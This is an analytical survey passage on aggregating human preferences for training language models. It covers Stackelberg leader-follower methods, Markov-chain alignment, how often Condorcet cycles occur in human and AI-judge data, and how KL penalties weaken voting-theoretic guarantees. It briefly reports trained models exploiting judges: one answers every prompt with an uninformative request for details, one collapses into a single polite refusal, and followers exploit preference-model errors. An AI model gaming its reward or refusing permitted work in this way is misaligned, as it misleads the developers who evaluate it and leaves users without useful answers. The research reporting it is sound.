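Proportional sampling will sometimes give a user an answer that most people reject, and the user is likely to be one of them. If 90% of people prefer one of two answers, always giving that answer satisfies 90% of users. Sampling in proportion satisfies 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, because the sampling does not depend on which answer the user prefers. Sampling can never satisfy more users than always giving the most popular answer, so it has to be justified on other grounds.

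One such argument is that a model's answers may have to represent a population. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But a single answer that states the split would serve the chain better than one drawn at random. Sampling is more useful where variety is itself valuable, and Halpern and colleagues suggest it for stories, images and recommendations.

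The objection is decisive when annotators disagree because some of them are mistaken. If 10% of annotators prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a drug, a proportional policy will give the wrong dose to one user in ten. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask for preference matching only on prompts with no single correct answer. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested or sensitive topics, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

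Someone must then decide which prompts involve values and which involve errors, and the usual data offer little help. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that, with one comparison per annotator, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly into two firm camps. Two comparisons per annotator can reveal the mix of preferences, given some assumptions about their structure. Developers would still need evidence about the facts to identify a misconception that many people hold firmly.

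Where the disagreement does reflect values, a developer does not have to leave each user's answer to chance. With an ensemble, the system can show every policy's answer, combine the answers into one statement, or use the policy that best fits what the user has said they want. If every user could choose, both the 90% and the 10% would get the answer they prefer. Halpern and colleagues still favour a small number of policies over one per person, partly because extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases and deepen polarisation.

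## Letting one answer respond to another

A user who dislikes an answer can ask for another, but the policies described so far draw the second answer without regard to the first. Some researchers replace the game in which two policies answer at once with a sequential one, in which each new answer is meant to improve on the one before.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train two policies. The leader π gives an answer y. The follower ω sees y and replies with y', which it wants people to prefer. The leader anticipates this and looks for an answer that is hard to improve on:

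max_π min_ω E[P(y ≻ y')] + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The weights τ_F and τ_L penalise each policy for leaving its own reference policy. Without penalties, the cycle in which 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A works out as follows:

| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | Share preferring the leader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.3 |
| B | A | 0.1 |
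| C | B | 0.4 |

The leader always answers C, whereas the maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Randomizing would not help the leader, because the follower sees the answer before replying. Pásztor and colleagues count always giving the same answer as an advantage where users need consistency. However, the follower beats C 60% of the time, while no rival beats the lottery on average.

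The leader's choice can differ from the lottery's most likely answer. If the majorities for B over C and for C over A swap sizes, A has the narrowest loss, so the leader always gives A, but the lottery still gives C with probability 4/7. In the even cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, every colour gets a 1/3 share in its worst comparison, so the leader may give any of them.

Penalties make both policies random. The best follower is

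ω*(y' | y) = ω_ref(y' | y) · exp(P(y' ≻ y)/τ_F) / Z(y),

where Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is larger when y is easier to beat. The best leader gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · Z(y)^(−τ_F/τ_L). With even reference policies and both weights at 0.1, the leader in the example gives C 65%, A 30% and B 5%. This formula comes from *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*; the version in Pásztor and colleagues' proof leaves the follower's penalty out of the leader's reward.

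Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues had used the same objective, with equal weights, a year earlier in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024). They turned it into a squared-error loss on existing comparisons, much as IPO does for a single policy. Given enough data, the solution does not depend on which responses the developers sampled most often. In their example, y₂ beats y₀ in 70% of comparisons and y₁ in 75%, while y₀ beats y₁ in 99%. When 70% of the sampled responses are y₁, DPO and IPO favour y₀, but the new method still favours y₂. The exact solution gives y₂ only slightly more probability than y₀, 39% against 36%, because the example uses a strong penalty.

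### The leader follows the minimax rule

Without penalties, the leader gives the response with the highest worst-case share. Voting theorists call this rule minimax or Simpson–Kramer, and *Split Cycle* (2020) defines its winners as the candidates whose largest majority loss is smallest. The rule is also the limit of Kim and colleagues' compromise as β grows, since their uᵢ is the same worst-case share. Known results about minimax apply to the leader, although Pásztor and colleagues do not analyse it as a voting rule.

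The leader is Condorcet-consistent, like that compromise with a large β. It also respects unanimity if everyone has a consistent ranking, because a response that everyone ranks below some other response has a worst share of zero, while any response that is someone's favourite has a worst share above zero.

The leader's strategy is not Smith consistent, and neither is the compromise. Suppose people choose between an answer W and three versions of another answer, V₁, V₂ and V₃. 40% of people rank W first and 60% rank it last. Everyone ranks the three versions next to one another, but people divide evenly among three rotations of the same order, so each version loses to another by two to one. In its worst pairwise comparison, W gets 40% of the vote and each version gets only 33%, so the leader always answers W, even though W loses to every version. The maximal lottery gives each version a probability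 of one third and never chooses W. Of the methods that *Stable Voting* (2021) discusses, only minimax, plurality and plurality with a runoff can elect a candidate who loses to every other.

Some theorists accept such failures. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) notes that the voting theorist Dan Felsenthal rejects minimax because of them, but the paper instead rejects the criteria that minimax fails. In W's defence, it is the closest to being a Condorcet winner, since just over 10% of people would have to change their minds to make it one, compared with about 17% for any of the versions. This is a weak defence for a language model, because its users get the answer that 60% of them like least.

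The example also shows that the leader is not independent of clones. If V₁ were the only version, the leader would give it, since 60% of people prefer it to W. Adding V₂ and V₃ changes the leader's answer to W. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) questions the margins between the clones in Tideman's original example, and argues that minimax would pass under a different definition of clones. This argument is somewhat persuasive for paraphrases, since people rarely have a strong preference between them. If no version beat another by more than 51 to 49, each would have a worst share of at least 0.49 and W could not win. Exact copies tie with each other and never change which answer the leader gives.

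### Refining an answer for one user

The follower is useful after training because a single user's taste may differ from the population's. A user who rejects the leader's answer can see the follower's reply, then ask the follower to improve on that reply.

Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with an evenly balanced cycle of three answers and a user who wants one particular answer. Independent draws from the maximal lottery include it within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. The leader and follower reach it within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three, because the follower goes around the cycle. But the gain here comes entirely from not repeating an answer, so a system that picked at random among the answers the user had not yet seen would do equally well.

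With many responses, the follower also has the advantage of skipping those that most people find worse. But the follower does not help a minority when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the leader gives the first and an unpenalised follower repeats it, because any other reply would lose.

The follower can also miss the Condorcet winner when it starts from another model's answer. Suppose 51% of people, instead of 40%, prefer W to the three versions. W is now the Condorcet winner, and the leader outputs it. But a follower given V₁ responds with the version that beats V₁ by two to one, because W beats V₁ by only 51 to 49. Further requests lead from version to version and never to W.

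### Experiments with leaders and followers

Sequential play also simplifies training. The best reply to a given answer does not depend on how often the leader gives that answer, so the follower has a fixed target, unlike the policies that circle in self-play. Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates the follower faster than the leader. One language model plays both roles. As the follower, it receives the prompt, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve that answer.

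Pásztor and colleagues could guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* proves that a related algorithm's final policies converge, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof assumes positive penalties and a follower that learns faster than the leader. It also assumes a separate probability for every response, so it does not cover neural networks.

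The main experiments used prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on five attributes. Pásztor and colleagues trained a reward model for each attribute and treated the five as voters, two of which favoured short and simple answers. These voters produced a cycle somewhere among 20 sampled responses on 57% of validation prompts, so this judge, unlike the one in the main COMAL experiments, could test how methods handle cycles. The table shows how often it preferred each policy's answers:

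| Starting model | Leader over Nash-MD | Follower over Nash-MD | Follower over leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

The follower's advantage over Nash-MD nearly disappears in the larger models, even though the follower needs two generations per answer instead of one. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that a different balance between the two roles would help the leader, and that the 3B leader was still improving when training stopped.

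The 0.5B follower also improved other models' answers. The judge preferred its revisions over the starting model's answers 80.3% of the time and over Nash-MD's answers 60.0% of the time. Nash-MD, given the same instruction, improved its own answers only 49.3% of the time, so training for revision matters. But the follower did almost as well against both models when it saw the leader's answers instead of theirs, winning 80.0% and 59.4% of the time. This suggests that it mostly learned to write better second answers in general and made little use of the specific weaknesses of the answer it was revising.

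A further test took the best of several answers on each attribute, to imitate a user who cares about one attribute and keeps asking for new answers. StackelbergGDA beat the starting model 73.8% of the time with one answer from each model and 77.3% with three. Nash-MD stayed at about 72%. Standard RLHF fell from 59% to 40% because its model had collapsed into repeating one polite refusal.

High scores from this judge do not guarantee good answers. In the 1.5B runs, the highest-scoring setting produced a model that answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. The experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1 Tulu 3, is therefore more informative, since it used outside benchmarks and a 70-billion-parameter judge in training:

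| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a length limit. The follower's answers were the most popular of the four but obeyed instructions least often. The longer prompt may be part of the reason, since the untrained model's score also fell, to 59.9%, when it acted as follower.

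Choi and colleagues found similar gains from revision. They trained LLaMA 7B on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. After the model had revised its summaries five times, GPT-4 preferred them to human-written ones 90% of the time, 15 percentage points more than for DPO. Models trained with DPO and IPO did not improve when asked to revise.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* repeated the comparison with Nash-MD on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using another judge and much shorter training, and found that the leader won 54.9% of the time instead of 37.7%. This is weak evidence for the Stackelberg objective, because another leader also won 54.9% against Nash-MD even though nothing in its training rewarded being preferred. That leader was trained only to give answers on which five preference models would agree, while its follower was trained to find replies that made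 them disagree.

That second game was meant to find errors in preference models, which any follower is likely to exploit. With this game, the share of comparisons that exceeded a fixed disagreement threshold and were also judged wrongly rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. Another language model supplied the correct verdicts. Developers could send such comparisons to human annotators, but the experiment did not test whether retraining on them makes the preference models more reliable.

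### A Markov chain over answers

A system could also use only a follower and let it revise its own answers indefinitely. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* takes the long-run frequencies of the answers as the target for training. From a current answer y, the chain moves to y' with probability

K(y → y') = π_ref(y') · exp(U(y, y')) / Z(y),

where U(y, y') is larger the more people prefer y' to y. The target is the stationary distribution μ, which one more step leaves unchanged: μ(y') = Σ μ(y) · K(y → y'). One choice is U(y, y') = γ · [P(y' ≻ y) − 1/2], where γ sets how strongly preferences steer the chain. The step is then exactly the reply of a penalised Stackelberg follower with τ_F = 1/γ, if the follower's reference policy ignores the earlier answer.

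The paper's own example is an even cycle with an even reference policy, where the chain and the maximal lottery both give each answer a third. They differ in the uneven cycle of A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, γ = 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Chain, γ = 10 | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| Chain, very large γ | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Maximal lottery | 14% | 29% | 57% |

When γ is very large, the chain always moves from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, so it spends equal time on each answer, whatever the sizes of the majorities.

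The paper proves that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution and that each step shrinks the distance to it by at least a constant factor. The factor depends on how far U is from a sum g(y) + f(y'). U has this form when it is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, and in that case the chain reaches the RLHF solution in one step. In the cycle above, each step leaves at most 23% of the distance with γ = 1, but the bound weakens to 99% with γ = 10. The paper also proves that when U is close to such a sum, the chain and NLHF with a KL penalty make nearly the same correction to the RLHF solution, and that two steps of the chain make most of that correction.

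The paper leaves the chain's voting properties to future work, but several follow from small calculations. With a finite γ, every response that the reference policy can give keeps some probability, so the chain is neither Condorcet-consistent nor Smith-consistent. A very large γ fixes this if the majorities contain no cycle, because each move then goes to a response that a majority prefers to the current one, until the chain reaches the Condorcet winner and stays there.

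A cycle among the answers that lose to W can defeat the repair. Take W and its three rivals again, with 51% of people preferring W to each version. Suppose the reference policy gives W half the probability and divides the rest evenly among the versions. With γ = 30, the chain gives W only 6%, and this share falls towards zero as γ grows. The chain rarely leaves W, but it returns even more rarely, because it usually moves from each version to the next. If people were indifferent between the versions, W would get 57%, and its share would rise towards 100% as γ grows. The chain therefore also fails independence of clones. Exact copies of an answer do harm if they increase its total reference probability, but not if they only divide it.

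When people disagree about the versions, the leader gives W even if 60% of them rank it last, and the chain moves away from W even if a majority ranks it first. The maximal lottery makes neither mistake. The paper's case for the chain is that NLHF optimizes against the worst possible opponent, which is needlessly pessimistic for a model whose users want a better answer than the last one. Nobody has yet tested the chain on a language model.

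### Risk-averse players

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) keeps simultaneous play but changes the equilibrium. In its risk-sensitive preference games, a player judges a response by more than its average win rate against the opponent's answers. A response that wins 50% against every answer may rank above one that wins 90% against half of them and 10% against the rest, even though both average 50%.

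Horwitz and colleagues prove that, with a sufficient KL penalty, the game has a single equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, so self-play with one model still works. When preferences form a cycle, this equilibrium generally differs from the one NLHF reaches. Without the penalty, a Condorcet winner is still an equilibrium, because an opponent that always gives the same answer creates no uncertainty. The paper uses a Stackelberg game only to correct errors in estimating risk from small samples, and neither policy receives the other's answer.

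## How often human preferences break the Bradley–Terry model

The choice of method matters only on prompts where different methods would train the policy to give different answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish four cases. Without ties, and with a very weak KL penalty, they work out as follows:

| Majority preferences on a prompt | Standard RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the Bradley–Terry model | Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
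| No cycle, but do not fit | Highest fitted reward, possibly not the Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
| A cycle below a Condorcet winner | Highest fitted reward, possibly not the Condorcet winner | Condorcet winner |
| No Condorcet winner | Highest fitted reward | A mixture of at least three responses |

We therefore need separate estimates of how often majority preferences form a cycle and how often they form no cycle but still do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Most of the theory concerns cycles.

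### Cycles under random rankings

Liu and colleagues assume that at least three annotators each draw a strict ranking of n responses, independently of one another. In the simplest version, called impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. The probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is then at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, even if there are only ever three annotators. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which is a mistake.

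A short argument shows why the theorem holds for three annotators. They produce a cycle among three responses only if they hold the three rotations of one order, as Ana, Bob and Carla do. If each annotator ranks the responses at random, this has a probability of 1/18. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3), which is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is much lower, because this calculation ignores trios drawn from more than one group.

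The second version replaces equal chances with the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator picks a response for first place with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The result has the same form if all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds.

A separate theorem covers the last row of the table. Under either version, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks like

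n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where m is the number of annotators and ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is 1/√n for three annotators, n^(−2/3) for five and 1/n for any even number. The decline is slow, and a winner is still the usual result when there are few responses. Three annotators with completely random rankings produce one 94% of the time for three responses and 89% of the time for four.

### Why random rankings overstate cycles

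Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each response's score equal to the logarithm of its weight. So the population fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly and has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because the annotators are a small sample of the population.

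Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry weights of 9, 6 and 4, so 60% of the population prefers the first to the second, 60% prefers the second to the third, and 69% prefers the first to the third. The majority preferences of three randomly chosen annotators form a cycle 4.2% of the time, and those of 101 annotators do so less than 0.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences. This follows if the aim is to reproduce the majorities of one small panel. If the panel is meant to represent a wider population, the theorem is closer to a result about sampling noise among many responses of similar quality.

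Impartial culture is the special case where all the weights are equal. Every pair of responses is then tied in the population, so adding annotators never settles which one is ahead. For three responses, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three annotators to about 8.8% with a very large odd number. Any shared opinion breaks these ties. If half of the population agrees on one ranking and the other half ranks at random, three annotators form a cycle 2.8% of the time. As the panel grows, each majority approaches 75% and the probability of a cycle approaches zero.

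People can also disagree strongly without producing cycles. *Coxeter Condorcet domains* (2026) studies sets of rankings that never produce a majority cycle, however many voters hold each ranking. In a familiar example, people rank a short, a medium and a long answer. Some like brevity and others like detail, but nobody ranks the medium answer last. Everyone who prefers short to medium must then also prefer short to long, so a majority for short over medium is also a majority for short over long. This rules out one direction of the cycle, and the same reasoning starting from the long answer rules out the other. Cycles need at least two independent grounds for disagreement, such as length and political slant.

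Election records are consistent with this. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections. If many voters had ranked the candidates at random, about 18% of elections with four candidates and 25% of those with five would have had no Condorcet winner. Only 73.62% of 22,309 internet polls had a Condorcet winner, but a missing winner can mean a tie instead of a cycle, and ties are common when few people vote. Neither percentage reflects cycles among the losing candidates.

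### Cycles in comparisons of AI outputs

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers ranked images that four AI models had made from the same prompt. They ranked the images on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. If five people rank four images at random, their majority preferences contain a cycle 21.1% of the time. The designers' rate was at or below that level for all nine criteria and significantly below it for four.

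With 80 prompts, the cycle rate has to fall to about 13% to be significantly below chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the other five criteria may also have had fewer cycles than random rankings would. Other measures showed that the designers agreed more than chance on every criterion. A panel of five can also easily form a cycle when the wider population of designers has none.

Zhu and colleagues also checked each designer's choices separately. A designer made six pairwise choices per prompt, and someone choosing at random would make circular choices in 62.5% of such sets. The released data contain no circular choices in 3,600 sets. This supports the common assumption that individuals have consistent rankings, although the interface may partly explain the result, because it kept presenting pairs until the designer's ranking was settled.

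Cycles have also appeared in comparisons of whole language models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations covering 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. It found a cycle among three of the weaker models. The data average about 170 conversations per pair of models, some of which ended in ties, so chance could have reversed the results of close contests. The data also pool many different prompts, so a cycle can arise because the models are good at different tasks, even if no single prompt has cyclic preferences.

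Two experiments from earlier sections involve cycles, but neither measured how often human majorities form them. Zhang and colleagues built their cyclic test set by switching between criteria in a public dataset's ratings. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Each criterion alone gives a consistent order, so the set tests whether a preference model can represent a cycle, not whether people have cyclic preferences. In the Stackelberg experiments, the cycles on 57% of prompts came from the votes of five reward models. The models' rankings were far from random, since the majority preferences from five random rankings of 20 responses would contain about 79 cycles of three on average.

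### The CoVal dataset

OpenAI's *CoVal* dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is better suited to the question, because many people ranked the same responses. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 synthetic prompts on contested values, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, a language model generated different views of the ideal answer and then wrote responses that expressed them. Participants ranked four of these responses, chosen at random.

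*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) explains that each participant could give two rankings, one of their personal preferences and one of what they thought would be best for the world. They could also mark responses as unacceptable. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained. Holliday and colleagues count 1,399 preference profiles, averaging about 17 voters each, probably because they treat the two kinds of ranking as separate profiles.

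One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. The responses are a balanced summary (A), a defence of personal choice (B), a defence of culinary tradition (C) and a call to give up beef (D). In the personal rankings of 14 participants, the majorities are:

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| A against C | 12 | 2 | 0 |
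| A against D | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| B against C | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| B against D | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| C against D | 10 | 0 | 4 |

There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner, but one person could reverse its lead over B. The responses express very different views, but most participants rewarded them for leaving the decision to the reader.

One prompt is not enough to estimate CoVal's overall cycle rate. Hitzig and colleagues focus on the criteria that participants wrote for good answers, and Holliday and colleagues focus on how often training methods violate voting axioms, which is different from the cycle rate. For comparison, if 17 people ranked four responses at random and without ties, about one prompt in six would have no Condorcet winner. Cycles may also be more common in CoVal than in ordinary training data, because its prompts and responses were designed to bring out disagreement, while many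 ordinary prompts have better and worse answers that most people can recognise.

### Cycles in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to compare responses, and these judges produce cycles of their own. *Close and Sort* (2026) measured them on data from JuStRank, a benchmark of AI judges. It grouped the systems under evaluation by ability, seven to a group, and formed 400 profiles per group from ten judges and 40 blocks of questions. In the six strongest groups, the share of profiles with a cycle was:

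| Group, strongest first | Profiles with a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.50% |
| 2 | 32.50% |
| 3 | 34.50% |
| 4 | 36.75% |
| 5 | 36.00% |
| 6 | 40.25% |

These rates are high but far below chance. If a coin toss decided each comparison, 99.8% of profiles with seven systems would contain a cycle. Judging from the numbers, each profile covers one judge and a whole block of questions, so the judge may be consistent on every question and still produce a cycle over the block, just as an election can produce a cycle when every voter is consistent.

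These figures should not be read as estimates for people, because cycles in an AI judge's preferences can have different causes. A human majority cycle reflects disagreement between people, each of whom may have good reasons. An AI judge's cycle may instead come from its errors, such as a preference for whichever response it reads first, or from the mixture of orderings that Chawla and colleagues found in language models' own choices. The cause affects the choice of method. If a cycle reflects real disagreement between people, there is a case for a policy that mixes its answers. But mixing reproduces the errors of an unreliable judge, so a reward model that averages them out may do better in that case.

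### Poor fit without a cycle

The theory suggests that poor fit without a cycle is much more common than a cycle, because any departure from the shares the model predicts counts as poor fit, but only one large enough to reverse a majority can create a cycle.

Dong and colleagues detect both with a cycle sum, which for three responses adds the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds are score differences that cancel, so the sum is zero. For Ana, Bob and Carla it is 3 · log 2, or about 2.08. It is about −1.39 when the preference shares are 0.6 for a over b, 0.6 for b over c and 0.9 for a over c, although these majorities form no cycle. They also prove that larger cycle sums force a larger log loss on any reward model that can tell the responses apart and whose scores stay within mild limits.

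Estimating the sum takes many labels. In the last example, with separate annotators for each pair, a developer would need about 80 labels per pair to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the misfit at the 5% level. With 17 per pair, the typical error in the estimate is about 1.1, nearly as large as the misfit. In the beef example, if a tie counts as half a vote for each side, the sum for A, B and C is only 0.14. That is close to a perfect fit, but 14 people are too few to rule out a substantial misfit.

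### Why ordinary datasets hide cycles

Many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so they can't show a cycle, which needs at least three. When a prompt has more responses, annotators may still see only some of the pairs, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* warns that errors in estimating preferences for the other pairs carry over into the equilibrium.

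The number of labels per pair also limits how well cycles can be detected. In the training data of HPSv2, a dataset of image preferences, each comparison has one annotator. If a different person labels each of the three pairs, the labels can form a cycle when the population has none, or hide one that exists. Single labels form a cycle 22% of the time with the Bradley–Terry shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, and 33% of the time with the real cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, so one such trio of labels is almost no evidence of whether the population has a cycle.

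Many trios together can provide a one-sided test. Let x, y and z be the population's shares for a over b, b over c and c over a. Independent single labels form a cycle with probability

xyz + (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z).

Under the Bradley–Terry model the two products are equal, so the square of each is x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) · z(1 − z). This is at most (1/4)³, so each product is at most 1/8 and their total is at most 25%. A rate clearly above 25% over several hundred prompts would therefore show that the model fails on some of them. A lower rate is inconclusive, since shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, which do not fit the model, give only 18%.

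Measuring cycles prompt by prompt requires a different kind of dataset, in which the same people rank several responses to each prompt. The responses should come from the policy in training rather than from a model told to express opposing views. The panels must also be large. If 55% of the population prefers one response, the majority of a 17-person panel will prefer the other about a third of the time, and it takes about 270 people for the panel's majority to match the population's 95% of the time.

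An odd number of annotators avoids ties, but very small even panels have a worse problem than ties. Four people with consistent rankings can never form a strict majority cycle among three responses. The three majority shares in such a cycle can add up to at most 2, but a strict majority of four people is at least three to one, so the shares would have to add up to at least 2.25.

Some annotators should also judge the same pairs twice, so that researchers can separate hesitation from firm disagreement. Researchers could then fit the Bradley–Terry model to the rankings, simulate panels of the same size from the fitted model, and count the cycles that appear by chance. Only a higher count in the real data would be evidence that the population's preferences are cyclic.

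## What the pull toward the starting model does to the guarantees

The proofs that NLHF selects the Condorcet winner and stays within the Smith set assume that no KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy. Shi and colleagues omit the penalty, and Liu and colleagues let its weight tend to zero. Developers keep the penalty because optimizing a model too far against its training signal makes it worse on other inputs, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls over-optimization.

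### The equilibrium with a penalty

Write ρ for the reference policy. In the penalised game, the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ ρ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ ρ).

Suppose the opponent's policy π' stays fixed. The first player then faces the same problem as in RLHF, with the win rate P(y ≻ π') in place of the reward. The closed form for RLHF therefore gives the best reply, which is proportional to ρ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ). The game has exactly one equilibrium, and both players use the same policy there, so setting π' = π gives the condition that COMAL solves in each round:

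π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

An exponential is never zero, so every response that the starting model can give keeps some probability. Strict Condorcet and Smith consistency therefore fail for every τ above zero. How much this matters depends on how much probability the losing responses keep, and one chance in a billion would matter little.

Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two responses. Whatever the policy, that response's win rate is 0.1 higher than the other's, so training multiplies its starting odds by exp(0.1/τ). The table shows its final probability for two starting points:

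| τ | Starts at 10% | Starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Above 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 45% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.125 | 20% | Below 0.001% |

Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results for 0.008. A τ of 0.008 is small enough for a majority winner that starts with a probability of 10%, but one that starts at one in a million would end at only 21%. Complete answers often start much lower than that. Holliday and colleagues measured how likely a base model was to give each of four answers to a prompt, and the least likely answer often had a probability below 10⁻²⁰ relative to the others.

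### How much of the majority guarantee remains

A weaker guarantee survives. Suppose a rival to the equilibrium policy always answers y. It wins P(y ≻ π) of comparisons instead of one half, but its penalty is τ · log(1/ρ(y)). At equilibrium the gain cannot exceed the added cost, so

P(y ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 + τ · log(1/ρ(y)).

With τ = 0.01, a response with a starting probability of 10% can beat the policy at most 52.3% of the time. For a starting probability of one in a million, the bound is 63.8%, and for one in 10²², it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. As τ shrinks to zero, the bound approaches one half for every response, and the policy approaches a maximal lottery (or the set of them, if there are several).

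At the other extreme, a large τ keeps π close to ρ. The response whose probability grows by the largest factor is then the one that most often beats the starting model's own answers, meaning the one with the highest Borda score measured against ρ. In the example of five voters ranking red, blue and green, if all three colours start equally likely, penalised NLHF puts red first when τ is above about 0.43, as the Borda count does, and blue first when τ is lower. With τ = 0.05, blue gets 83% of the probability. A strong penalty can therefore change which voting rule the method resembles, as well as how strongly it applies that rule.

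Population consistency holds at any τ if the groups share a starting model. Suppose two groups each lead to the same policy π. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium formula shows that log(π/ρ) equals each group's win rates against π, divided by τ, plus a constant. Pooling the groups averages their win rates, so π also solves the pooled game.

Unanimity holds only in a weaker form. If everyone ranks y above y', then y has the higher win rate and training raises its probability by a larger factor. But y' can still be more likely after training if it started far enough ahead.

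*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* credits Korkmaz with proving that the penalised equilibrium satisfies population consistency, a regularised form of unanimity, approximate resistance to misreporting and independence of irrelevant alternatives. This cannot be independence in the everyday sense, because in the colour example with τ = 0.05, blue is 5.7 times as likely as red when green is available and 7.4 times as likely when it is not. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* also argues that a penalty improves the axiomatic properties of the rule behind NLHF, while the Borda count still fails key axioms. But whether a penalty favours NLHF over reward training depends on which axioms one checks, and three others give less favourable results.

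### When more support makes a response less likely

In November 2026, Holliday and colleagues treated DPO and NLHF as reference-dependent probabilistic voting rules, which take people's preferences and a starting distribution and return a new distribution. They gave each response its own probability and left out how a language model generalises between similar texts, so any odd behaviour they found comes from the aggregation itself. Lean, a proof-checking language, has verified all the proofs.

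Their first axiom is monotonicity, which maximal lotteries violate because moving a response up in someone's ranking can lower its probability. In the lottery for the cycle of A, B and C, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and A's probability is 1/7. If the share of people who prefer A to B rises from 90% to 100%, those margins become 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 1 for C. A's probability then falls to 1/8, while C's rises from 4/7 to 5/8. This happens because B, the only response that beats C, now loses to A by a larger margin.

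People with consistent rankings cannot produce that particular cycle, but they can produce the same effect. Suppose the population is divided as follows:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25% | A, B, C |
| 15% | B, C, A |
| 45% | C, A, B |
| 15% | B, A, C |

The lottery again gives A 1/7. If a third of the last group moves A into first place, A drops to 1/8.

Holliday and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues with noting this failure for NLHF without a penalty. They prove that penalised NLHF is monotonic for all preferences and starting models if and only if τ, the strength of the penalty, is at least 3/8. If everyone ranks the responses, with ties allowed, the threshold falls to 1/8.

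The case of three responses shows where these numbers come from. Raising x against y has a direct effect, since x now wins more often, and an indirect one, since the policy changes and x meets different opponents. For a very small change, the calculation in the proof reduces to a simple test. The change makes x less likely exactly when

π(x) · π(z) · [M(x, y) + M(y, z) + M(z, x)] > 2τ,

where z is the third response. The product π(x) · π(z) is at most 1/4. The three margins add up to at most 3 in general, and to at most 1 if everyone has a ranking, because such a person can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle. The left-hand side is therefore at most 3/4 or 1/4, which gives the bounds of 3/8 and 1/8. The full proof extends the argument to any number of responses by bounding the indirect effect in the same way.

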